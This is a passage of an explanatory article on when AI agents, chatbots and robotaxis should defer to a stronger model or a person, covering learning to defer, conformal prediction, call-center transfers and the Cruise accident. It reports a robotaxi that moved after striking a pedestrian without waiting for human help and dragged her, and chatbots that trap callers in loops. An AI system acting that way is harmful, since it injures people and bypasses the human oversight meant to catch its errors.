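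Shaikh's simulation shows how much an agent can gain by waiting to hand over when waiting is harmless. A small model writes an answer in 40 steps and can hand over to a stronger one at any point. The best policy is to hand over only if confidence drops below a threshold that rises from 2% to 8% during the work, or is below 75% at the end. An agent that compared only handing over now with finishing alone handed over 62% of questions at the first step. It spent more and got fewer answers right. But a half-written answer affects nobody, so a mistake does no harm until the end. Such low thresholds during the work would be dangerous for an agent that moves money or deletes files as it goes.

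### Learning where the helper is weak

The basic rule treats the helper's reliability as a single number, but people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass difficult cases to a doctor. The program is poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, so it might pass all of them on. But if it gets 70% of these cases right and the doctor gets only 60% right, the program should decide for itself, even though it is unsure.

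Earlier methods charged a program a fixed penalty for every case it passed on, which amounts to assuming that the doctor is equally reliable on all of them. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the helper's own loss on each case, and named the approach learning to defer. The program learns to minimize the total, over all cases, of

(1 − s) × the program's loss + s × the helper's loss

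where s is 1 if it defers and 0 if it decides.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when asking is free, the program makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. This is the threshold rule with c = 0 and a separate h for every case. They also gave a practical way to learn it:

1. Collect past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer.
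2. Give an ordinary classifier one extra output, which means "defer".
3. Train it to favor the correct answer in every case, and also to favor "defer" in the cases that the expert got right.
4. In use, defer when the "defer" output is at least as high as the output for every answer.

A simpler approach is to train the classifier alone, train another model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can do worse than training the two together. A classifier with limited capacity or data cannot learn everything, so it should concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. It can do that only if it learns about the expert at the same time. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert that knew five of ten categories, their method got 70.1% right, while the simpler one got 62.3%.

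They also simulated a typical person using labels that real people had given to a set of images. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The classifier handled about half of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy. The simpler approach reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

Learning to defer assumes that the helper's past decisions are a good guide to future ones. If a new employee replaces the one whose decisions the program learned from, the program will keep sending the cases that suited the old employee. The program's own accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the extra mistakes occur in the cases it sends to the new employee. The method also needs many cases with known correct answers, which a hospital may have but a bakery with one owner probably does not.

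Later work extends the method to several helpers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops ways to choose among them and points out that several earlier training methods can miss a perfect division of labor even when the program can learn one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers helpers who vary.

### Setting a failure rate in advance

The methods described so far need a good estimate of the agent's chance of being right. KnowNo, a planning system for robots, instead lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate and works out when the robot must ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built it on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

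For a robot that may fail in 15% of cases, it works as follows:

1. The developers collect 400 example situations and label the correct next step in each.
2. In each situation, a language model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives every option a score.
3. The developers rank the 400 scores that the model gave to the correct options. The cutoff is the score in place 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st highest.
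4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the cutoff.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.30, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the plastic bowl scores 0.48 and the metal one 0.41, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might score 0.93 and be the only one left.

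The correct option scored at least as high as the cutoff in about 85% of the examples, so it should do so in about 85% of new situations of the same kind. This holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. A worse model leads to a lower cutoff, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favor options D and E regardless of their content, the system still met its target but asked in 86% of situations, up from 67%. They also made the cutoff slightly stricter than in the steps above, so the guarantee would hold for 99% of the sets of examples they might have drawn.

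For tasks with several steps, each example's score is the lowest score that any correct step received. The guarantee then covers the whole task, not each step separately.

The table shows results with real robots. In one task, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. In the other, a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, added options in order of score until their total score passed a threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often.

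| | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting: Simple Set | | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting: no help | | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: no help | | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both tasks. In the kitchen, though, it completed the task in only 76% of trials, because its guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether the robot manages to carry it out. The robot was also far from independent, since it needed human help in 92% of those trials.

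KnowNo also doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. It counts putting a metal bowl in a microwave and putting an apple in the wrong bin as one failure each. A user who wants to avoid fires has to choose a low failure rate for everything, and then answer many questions about low-stakes choices, such as which bin an apple goes in.

The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the correct option. If the robot asks in 67% of situations and the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, human error alone can cause up to 6.7% of all tasks to fail, and a promised success rate of 85% can fall to about 78%. Ren and colleagues state this assumption and suggest including human error in future versions.

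The new situations must also resemble the examples. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another where people keep different things and give instructions differently. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a known mathematical result that the protection lost depends on how far the distribution of the robot's errors has shifted. New surroundings therefore do little harm if the robot's errors stay much the same.

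*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) partly addresses cases where the mix of situations changes but the kinds of situation do not. It uses a classifier to estimate which kind each new case is and adjusts the cutoff to match. In a test on artificial data, this maintained the promised success rate, while the standard method did not. Kinds of situation missing from the examples would still be a problem. *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds on KnowNo differently, by training the language model itself to work well with conformal prediction.

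### Escalating to a stronger model

An agent can also turn to a more capable model, which is cheaper than a person and available at any hour. Shaikh's Bayesian self-escalation lets a small "junior" model hand over to a larger "senior" one partway through an answer. The method starts with the junior's usual success rate as the estimated chance that the answer will be right. After each token, it updates the estimate using a signal such as how evenly the junior's predictions are spread over possible next tokens. The size and direction of the update depend on how much more common the signal's value is in right answers than in wrong ones. When the estimate falls below the threshold, the junior stops and passes the question and its work so far to the senior.

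Shaikh tested a simplified version, with a constant threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The junior was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the senior was a related model with 7 billion. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with the junior handing over 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through its answer. The combination generated slightly fewer tokens than the junior alone because it abandoned failing answers early. A system that let the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over needed 41% more tokens than the junior alone to reach the same accuracy. The reduction in tokens is large, but this is one experiment with two small models.

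The theory assumes that the senior is equally reliable on every question, but in the experiment the senior was much less reliable on the tasks where the junior needed help. The senior solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed (56%), compared with about 96% of the tasks that the junior could already do, a figure calculated from the totals.

For any helper, h in the threshold rule should be the helper's success rate on the cases the agent would actually send. Someone who sets h to the senior's overall success rate of 81% will expect too much from handing over the hardest tasks. A person may do better than the senior model did, since two related models probably share many blind spots, while the bakery's owner may know where the customer lives. But a person is slower and can get tired.

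### Asking whenever a situation is unfamiliar

An agent's confidence is least reliable in situations unlike any it has seen, which are also where the agent may do permanent harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore have the agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it is confident.

In their model, the agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. The agent has to avoid catastrophe every time, so its overall chance of doing so is the product of the chances at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

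Their first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. There are always situations it has not asked about, and what it learned elsewhere may not apply to them.

The positive result needs two main assumptions. One is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the risk growing in proportion to the difference between them. The other is that the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, when mistakes are harmless. The agent then proceeds like this:

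1. It keeps a record of unfamiliar situations in which it asked, with the mentor's answers.
2. In a new situation, it predicts what the mentor would do.
3. It looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action.
4. If that situation is too different, it asks. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.
5. From time to time it also asks at random, to improve its predictions.

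Learning keeps the agent's mistakes few, and the similarity check keeps each one from being very dangerous. Plaut and colleagues prove that over a long enough period, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, while the share of situations where it asks for help falls toward zero.

A guarantee that an agent will be "as safe as the mentor" is only reassuring if the mentor is safe. If the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent can cause one too and still satisfy the guarantee. The paper suggests that if no reliably safe mentor exists for some application, it may be better not to build that application. The guarantee also requires the mentor to answer before the agent has to act, so it doesn't cover harm that occurs during the wait.

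A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may be safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their job well when some actions permanently rule out others. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting failure. The agent cannot find out which is which by trying them, but a mentor can tell it.

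The agent may still have to ask a very large number of questions. Over T steps, the proven limit on requests grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving aside constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 requests with one feature and more than 500,000 with ten. These are worst-case limits, and an agent might do much better in practice, especially if it started with some training data. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to build. The theory avoids the need for calibrated confidence only by assuming that the agent can always recognize an unfamiliar situation.

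*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), a follow-up without a mentor, lets the agent decline to act and receive a safe, neutral result. Caution is then enough for the agent to learn in some settings, but not if every situation is far from its experience, because it never has a safe way to find out which actions are worth taking. The approach also works only where declining to act is safe, as it is when an agent leaves a courier booking unsent but not when it stops a car in a freeway lane.

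## Why do automated call centers fail to pass callers to a person?

A call center can use the same kind of threshold rule as any other agent, but the company sets the threshold and the caller bears most of the harm if the call isn't transferred. Some callers get stuck because the software can't tell that they need a person, and others because the company has little reason to let them reach one.

### What triggers a transfer?

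A phone menu can react only to the keys a caller presses or the few words it recognizes. Simple chatbots are not much more flexible. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes programs that follow a decision tree or match keywords to preset replies. An agent that runs on a language model can use the whole conversation, and it transfers the caller by using a tool, much as it would to look up an order.

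Five events commonly trigger a transfer, and each trigger misses some callers.

| Trigger | How the system detects it | Callers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | A menu option, a keyword, or a language model's reading of the message | Those who don't know the option exists or who use other words |
| Repeated misunderstanding | A count of failed attempts or similar messages | Those who get a fluent answer to the wrong question |
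| Anger | Emotional wording or, on the phone, tone of voice | Those who stay polite and then hang up |
| Policy limit | A rule that reserves some cases for employees, such as large refunds | Those whose case the software puts in the wrong category |
| Low confidence | A score below a cutoff | Those to whom the software gives a confident wrong answer |

A bank dispute can fail to set off several triggers at once. The CFPB found that some chatbots recognize a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. A customer who writes "I never bought this" may not have used them. The chatbot may then look up the transaction and repeat the record that the customer says is wrong. Because the software logs this as an answered question, a rule that counts failed attempts does not include it.

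### Can software tell when a chat needs a person?

In *Time to Transfer* (2020), Liu, Gao and colleagues tested whether a program could tell when a chatbot should hand a customer over to a person. They collected 7,500 conversations between customers and sales chatbots on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Experts marked a message for handover if the customer asked for a person, received a poor answer or showed annoyance, and sometimes if either side repeated itself. They marked about 19% of the messages, and 93% of the conversations contained at least one marked message.

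The researchers' model checked messages for difficult text (long messages and rare words), negative emotion, and similarity to earlier messages. Its F1 score, calculated the same way as Ask-F1, was 67% for clothing sales and 69% for makeup, compared with 62% for the best existing method in both. If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss about a third of the marked messages, and about a third of its alarms would be false. False alarms would probably be more common in a service where most conversations go well.

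Repetition was a better sign than anger that a chat needed a transfer. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered F1 by 3.5 points for clothing and 5.5 for makeup, while removing the emotion score lowered it by only 1.1 and 3.6. A follow-up, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), predicted transfers and customer satisfaction together. Signs that a chat needed a transfer helped it identify dissatisfied customers better than emotional wording alone did.

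Anger may matter more for what happens after a failure. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) summarizes experiments in which people whose problem went unsolved rated the company lower if its chatbot was humanlike. The chatbot's style made no difference when it solved the problem. The researchers traced the effect to higher expectations, and found that angry customers reacted less badly when the company lowered those expectations beforehand. Keeping an angry customer with a named, cheerful chatbot that can't solve the problem therefore seems unwise.

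A transfer one message too early is a small mistake, but an ordinary F1 score treats it as a complete miss. Liu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for each transfer the program proposed:

credit = exp(−d² ÷ 2T²)

Here d is the number of messages between the proposed transfer and the nearest marked one, and T sets how tolerant the score is. With T = 1, a transfer that is one message off scores 0.61. Another setting penalizes either early or late transfers more heavily. At 0.5, a transfer one message early scores 0.72 and one message late scores 0.37. At −0.5, these scores swap. The choice depends on whether the company would rather take up its employees' time with early transfers or try the customer's patience with late ones. The researchers weighted early and late transfers equally in their main results.

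However, their score ignores marked messages that the program missed, as long as it proposed at least one transfer, because it averages the credit over only the proposed transfers. In one of their test conversations, the experts marked a long, unhelpful reply about a discount (message 7), a customer who did not understand how to order (message 9) and the question "Is any human here?" (message 12). The new model flagged all three, plus message 10 by mistake, and would earn 0.90, while a program that waited until the customer asked for a human in message 12 would earn a perfect 1.

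### Do newer agents transfer the right customers?

Those chatbots predate modern language-model agents, which are often tested on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In this test, a language model plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent has a company policy to follow and tools for changing records and transferring the customer to a person. At the end, the test compares the company's database with the correct one.

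This comparison catches some wrong decisions about transfers. An agent fails if it transfers a customer whose refund it should have made, because the refund is missing from the database. It also fails if it makes a refund that the policy reserves for employees. But when the agent has no permission to do what the customer wants, the correct database is the unchanged one. The agent leaves the database unchanged whether it transfers the customer, wrongly refuses to, or repeats a useless answer until the customer leaves.

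In the first results, Yao and colleagues found that leading agents of 2024, such as one running on GPT-4o, solved fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail tasks, their chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. In a call center, two people with the same problem could therefore get different treatment. Models have improved greatly since then, but the test still has faults. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test to Japanese, reports that the original still contains tasks that no agent can solve. An agent would fail these tasks even if it sensibly passed them to a person. *J-tau* also reports that the original's way of combining scores overestimates some models.

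The simulated customers are another weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) put people in the customer's role for 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent and scoring, to measure how differently people and simulated customers behave. Patience matters for transfers because a patient simulated customer gives an agent extra chances that a real caller might not. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a variant, τ-Trait, that changes customer traits such as impatience to test whether agents remain reliable.

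So a higher tau-bench score does not by itself show that an agent transfers the right people. To check that, a developer would have to count needless and missed transfers separately.

### What the containment rate hides

Companies often judge an automated system by its containment rate, the share of customer contacts it ends without passing the customer to a person. Suppose 100 people call and the system transfers 20 of them, for a containment rate of 80%. If 20 of the other 80 give up, the system has solved only 60 problems. Forty callers needed a person and half of them got one, so the system's recall, as defined earlier for agents that ask questions, is 50%.

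The rate can rise while the service gets worse. Suppose the company moves the option to speak to an employee deeper into the menu, and 10 of the 20 callers who used to find it now hang up. If employees solve every case they receive, the results are:

| | Option easy to find | Option hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the system | 60 | 60 |
| Solved by an employee | 20 | 10 |
| Caller gave up | 20 | 30 |
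| Containment rate | 80% | 90% |
| Problems solved in total | 80 | 70 |

A manager who sees only the containment rate would call this an improvement. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction compared with human service. At that rate, the company in the left-hand column credits its system with saving $56 on 80 contained contacts, but $14 of that comes from people the system did not help.

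To tell whether callers' problems were solved, the company has to find out what happened after they left, for example by checking whether they called again about the same problem. Even that check misses people who gave up for good.

### The gatekeeper model

Economists studied this kind of decision before chatbots were common. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a service in which a gatekeeper, such as a family doctor or a first-line support worker, diagnoses each problem and then either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to succeed with harder problems. The model calculates the share of customers the gatekeeper should refer, based on the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist.

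A simplified version shows how it works. An attempt by the gatekeeper costs g and succeeds with probability f. A specialist costs s and always succeeds. If the gatekeeper fails, the customer goes to the specialist anyway, having lost time and patience worth m. An attempt is worthwhile when

g + (1 − f)(s + m) < s

which simplifies to

f > (g + m)/(s + m)

Suppose an attempt costs $1, a specialist costs $8 and a failed attempt costs the customer $2. The gatekeeper should try every problem that it has more than a 30% chance of solving. If 100 problems range evenly from certain success to certain failure, it should try the easiest 70 and refer the other 30. This costs $555 in total, compared with $600 if the gatekeeper tried everything and $800 if every customer went straight to a specialist.

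Pay can lead gatekeepers to refer too few or too many customers. Gatekeepers who earn a bonus for every case they close without a referral will attempt hopeless cases, while those paid for every customer they see will refer too many, because a referral is quicker than a repair. The employer can't easily correct either habit if only the gatekeeper knows how hard each problem was.

Workload can also affect referrals. *Gatekeepers at work*, a study of a maternity unit, found that midwives with more patients to look after referred a larger share of them to specialists. Software doesn't get tired in this way, and can serve callers as attentively on a busy day as on a quiet one. It doesn't earn a bonus either, but its instructions and targets come from a company that saves money on each call that doesn't reach a person, so it can behave much like a worker who earns a bonus for keeping calls. The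 company has a record of every conversation, so it can check the software's referrals far more easily than it could check a doctor's, but callers and regulators can't see how many calls the software kept when it had no hope of resolving them.

A more serious difference is that callers may give up after the software fails. In the model, a failed case always reaches the specialist, so the company pays for a bad attempt. For a problem the software cannot solve, a direct transfer costs the company $8. If the software tries first and half of these callers then give up, the company pays $1 for the attempt and an average of $4 for specialists, or $5 in total. With these costs, making callers try the software first is cheaper whenever more than one in eight of them give up, even though the software never helps them.

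The company does have a reason to connect callers to a person sooner, because callers who give up may take their business elsewhere. In this example, having the automated system try first stops being cheaper once each caller who gives up costs the company more than $6 in future profit. A shop that depends on repeat customers could easily lose that much, while a business whose callers can't leave risks much less.

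### Doom loops at banks and lenders

In one complaint to the CFPB, a person said a debt collector had demanded money they did not owe. The phone line asked for account details and the online chat told them to log in, but they had no account. And since they weren't a customer, they couldn't take their business elsewhere. In another complaint, a person whose credit-card payment was due that day went in circles with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

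The CFPB uses the term "doom loops" for cases where a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. It attributes them largely to problems the chatbot can't handle, but it also raises the possibility that a company might prefer automation because software is less likely to waive a fee or negotiate. If so, a missed transfer would benefit the company beyond saving an employee's time.

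Complaints cannot show how common doom loops are, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator. A survey that the CFPB cites found that 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a person afterward because the chatbot had failed to help. Many people were exposed, since all ten of the biggest US commercial banks used chatbots and about 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022.

In its study, the CFPB warned companies that existing consumer-finance law applies to chatbots, so a bank may be liable if its software gives false information or fails to recognize a dispute. The study did not create a right to reach a person.

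### The companies' case for automation

Companies have good reasons to automate the first stage. Many questions are simple, and a chatbot answers them immediately, at any hour. In the gatekeeper example, sending everyone to a specialist was the most expensive of the three policies. Sending every caller to a person would also lengthen the wait for those who need one.

In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), the news sent shares in the call-center company Teleperformance down sharply. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told Customer Experience Dive that customers had often called with questions as simple as whether they had paid.

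In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". The company began to hire human agents again, but this was only a partial retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. Later that year, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, as Customer Experience Dive reported. Klarna seems to have concluded that it needed both more automation for simple questions and better access to people for the rest. Its figures measure labor saved, not how many customers got their problem solved.

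A company can also use AI to make its employees faster. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser who once needed about 15 screens and 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a prompt. When employees work faster, each transfer costs less, so the company can afford to transfer more callers. If the specialist in the gatekeeper example cost 64% less, or $2.88 instead of $8, the gatekeeper should refer about 61 of the 100 customers rather than 30.

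### Why callers try to skip the chatbot

Many callers ask for a person before the software can help them. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) ran online experiments with real rewards to study this reluctance to use chatbots. People used the chatbot more when it performed better, but still less than would have minimized their expected time.

To see what minimizing time means, suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes and solves 60% of problems, while reaching an employee and getting an answer takes 10. A caller who starts with the chatbot needs an average of

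2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes

and should therefore try it first. Kagan and colleagues found that people dislike any service that begins with an imperfect first stage and may then pass them on, and they named this "gatekeeper aversion". The published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, adds that algorithm aversion, a distrust of automated decisions, can make the reluctance stronger.

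Companies can fairly argue from this that a request for a person doesn't prove that the caller needs one. But avoiding the chatbot may be sensible in real call centers. If a caller whose chatbot fails spends another 15 minutes looking for a way out, the expected time rises to 2 + 0.4 × 25, or 12 minutes, which is longer than waiting for an employee. A company that hides the transfer option to discourage impatient callers therefore gives them more reason to avoid the chatbot next time.

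### What the employee needs to know

A transfer can also fail after it goes through, if the employee doesn't know what came before. One customer told the CFPB that a bank's chat service promised to open a dispute and give them a provisional credit within 48 hours. When they returned the following week, a second chat agent confirmed that no dispute existed and promised to open one, but could not provide a case number. Two days later, the dispute still hadn't appeared, and the customer was talking to a third agent. It isn't clear which of these agents were human, but each new conversation began without a reliable record of the previous one.

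For a handoff to be useful, the employee should know the topic of the call, what the caller wants, what the software has already tried and promised, and whether it has checked the caller's identity. A summary saves the caller from repeating all this, but it may be written by the same software that misidentified the problem. If a caller reports a broken vase and the software classifies the call as a parcel-tracking request, the summary will probably contain the same mistake. The employee can catch it by keeping the full conversation at hand and asking the caller to confirm the problem in a sentence.

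### A legal right to reach a person

A Spanish customer service law, *Ley 10/2025*, makes access to a person a legal requirement. Spain's official gazette, the BOE, published it on December 27, 2025. The law covers basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, whatever the size of the company. It also covers other businesses that sell to consumers if they have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million.

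The law forbids companies from offering only an answering machine or chatbot. A customer who contacts a company by phone or electronically can ask for a person at any point, starting with the main menu. Companies must meet 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average", which seems to mix a percentage target with an average. A customer who is unhappy with the employee can ask for a supervisor during the same call. If none is available within three minutes, the company may call back the same working day. Companies may not cut customers off because they have waited too long.

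Several provisions close loopholes. A call counts as answered only once the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person, so a company cannot meet its target for answering calls with a recording. Companies must give customers a reference number for each complaint, which would have helped the customer with the missing dispute. They also bear the burden of proving that they comply, and most must measure their service every year and pay for an outside audit.

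The law gave companies twelve months to adapt. Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, puts the deadline at December 28, 2026, so it's too early to judge the results. Banks and telecommunications companies follow their own sectors' rules first, and banks are exempt from the law's measurement and audit requirements.

The right to speak to a person also depends on the customer asking for one, so it doesn't help a caller who accepts a wrong answer or hangs up without asking. Satisfaction surveys may miss these callers too, because the law bars a company from surveying customers until it has resolved their case, and the case of someone who gives up may never be resolved.

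## What is a safe state for a vehicle waiting for help?

A driverless car waiting for human help still takes up part of the road, and the danger depends on where it has stopped. The wait may last a few seconds if a remote worker only has to answer a question, or hours if someone has to come and move the car.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers take their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. At Level 3 of its scale, a person must be ready to take over when the system fails. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

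J3016 allows a vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition" by stopping in its current path, leaving the lane or returning to its depot, and it doesn't require the vehicle to choose the least risky of these. The safety specialist Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. J3016 is also voluntary and sets no performance requirements.

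A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that the definition is circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach with its present abilities, every system reaches one every time. A car that can only brake in its lane would then qualify as Level 4. The commentary therefore proposes distinguishing the "attainable" condition, which is the best the vehicle can do, from the "expected" condition, which is the best a fully working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road.

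If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the system may only be able to stop in the lane, but it is still expected to reach the shoulder. A system that stops in the lane in the second case has failed, even if it did the best it could with the equipment that still worked.

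### Four options

A vehicle in trouble usually has four options, listed here roughly in order of how much they demand of it.

The vehicle can continue slowly. J3016 gives the example of a faulty brake that pulls a car to the left. The system corrects the steering and drives on in a "limp-home" mode until it can stop. Driving slowly is only a way of reaching a safe state, and a slow car on a fast road is a hazard.

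The vehicle can leave the lane and stop somewhere away from traffic, such as a side street or a parking lot. This is often the best place for a long wait, but getting there requires the longest drive on equipment that may be failing.

The car can pull over to the shoulder or curb. The drive is shorter, but the car crosses space where a cyclist or pedestrian may be, and some bridges and elevated roads have no usable shoulder.

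Finally, it can stop in the lane, which requires little more than working brakes. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes this as sometimes the preferred option and sometimes the only one. A stopped car with its hazard lights on may be only a nuisance on a quiet street, but on a freeway another car could hit it at 65 miles per hour, with nearly seven times the kinetic energy it would have at 25.

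A simple calculation shows when a vehicle should move out of the lane. Let *a* be the risk of a collision per minute in the lane and *b* the risk per minute on the shoulder. The move itself carries a one-time risk *m*, and the wait lasts *t* minutes. Moving is safer when

m + bt < at

which simplifies to

m < (a − b)t

Take some invented numbers for a freeway, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per minute in the lane and 1 in 100,000 on the shoulder. For a wait of 20 minutes, the car should move if the maneuver has less than a 0.18% chance of causing a collision. On a quiet street, where the lane might carry a risk of 1 in a million per minute and the curb almost none, the limit falls to 0.002%. There the car should stay put unless it is very sure that its path is clear. (The formula treats all collisions as equally bad, so a fuller version would weight each by its likely severity.)

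*m* is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on the vehicle's information about itself and its surroundings. A car with a damaged sensor may not detect the obstacle that makes the maneuver dangerous. It may also have misidentified what just happened to it.

### The Cruise accident

On October 2, 2023, at 9:29 p.m., an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 miles per hour, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

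The report Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel came with a technical analysis of the causes. Koopman combined the timelines in the two documents. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her completely. |
| −0.25 seconds | The software commands braking and steering. |
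| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops. |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistance connects, with the maneuver already under way. |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, triggers a gradual stop. |
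| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, as it moved to reach a minimal risk condition. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The technical analysis found no hardware or software fault. The software had mistaken a run-over for a side impact, and an error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected the legs after the collision and never identified or tracked them. The analysis concedes that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

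Koopman argues that the car failed to get help when it needed it. It had just struck what its software treated as a possible person, and it moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The remote workers soon had pictures and sound, and reported seeing a pedestrian "flung onto hood". If the car had stood still for ten seconds, they might have had time to intervene. In the formula's terms, waiting ten more seconds in a 25-mph street would have done almost no harm, while *m* was enormous and the software had not detected this. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has located every pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it.

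Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane as fast as possible. This is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it. He also advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible, since the company commissioned them to regain trust, and parts of the technical one are redacted.

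Once the car had stopped on top of the woman's leg, its safest option was to stay there. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact and told the remote workers, through the car's communication link, to keep it still while they freed her. A bystander had called the crews, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did.

At first, Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November. Koopman's companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), cites a news report that Cruise paid the woman more than $8 million.

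### The Wuhan outage

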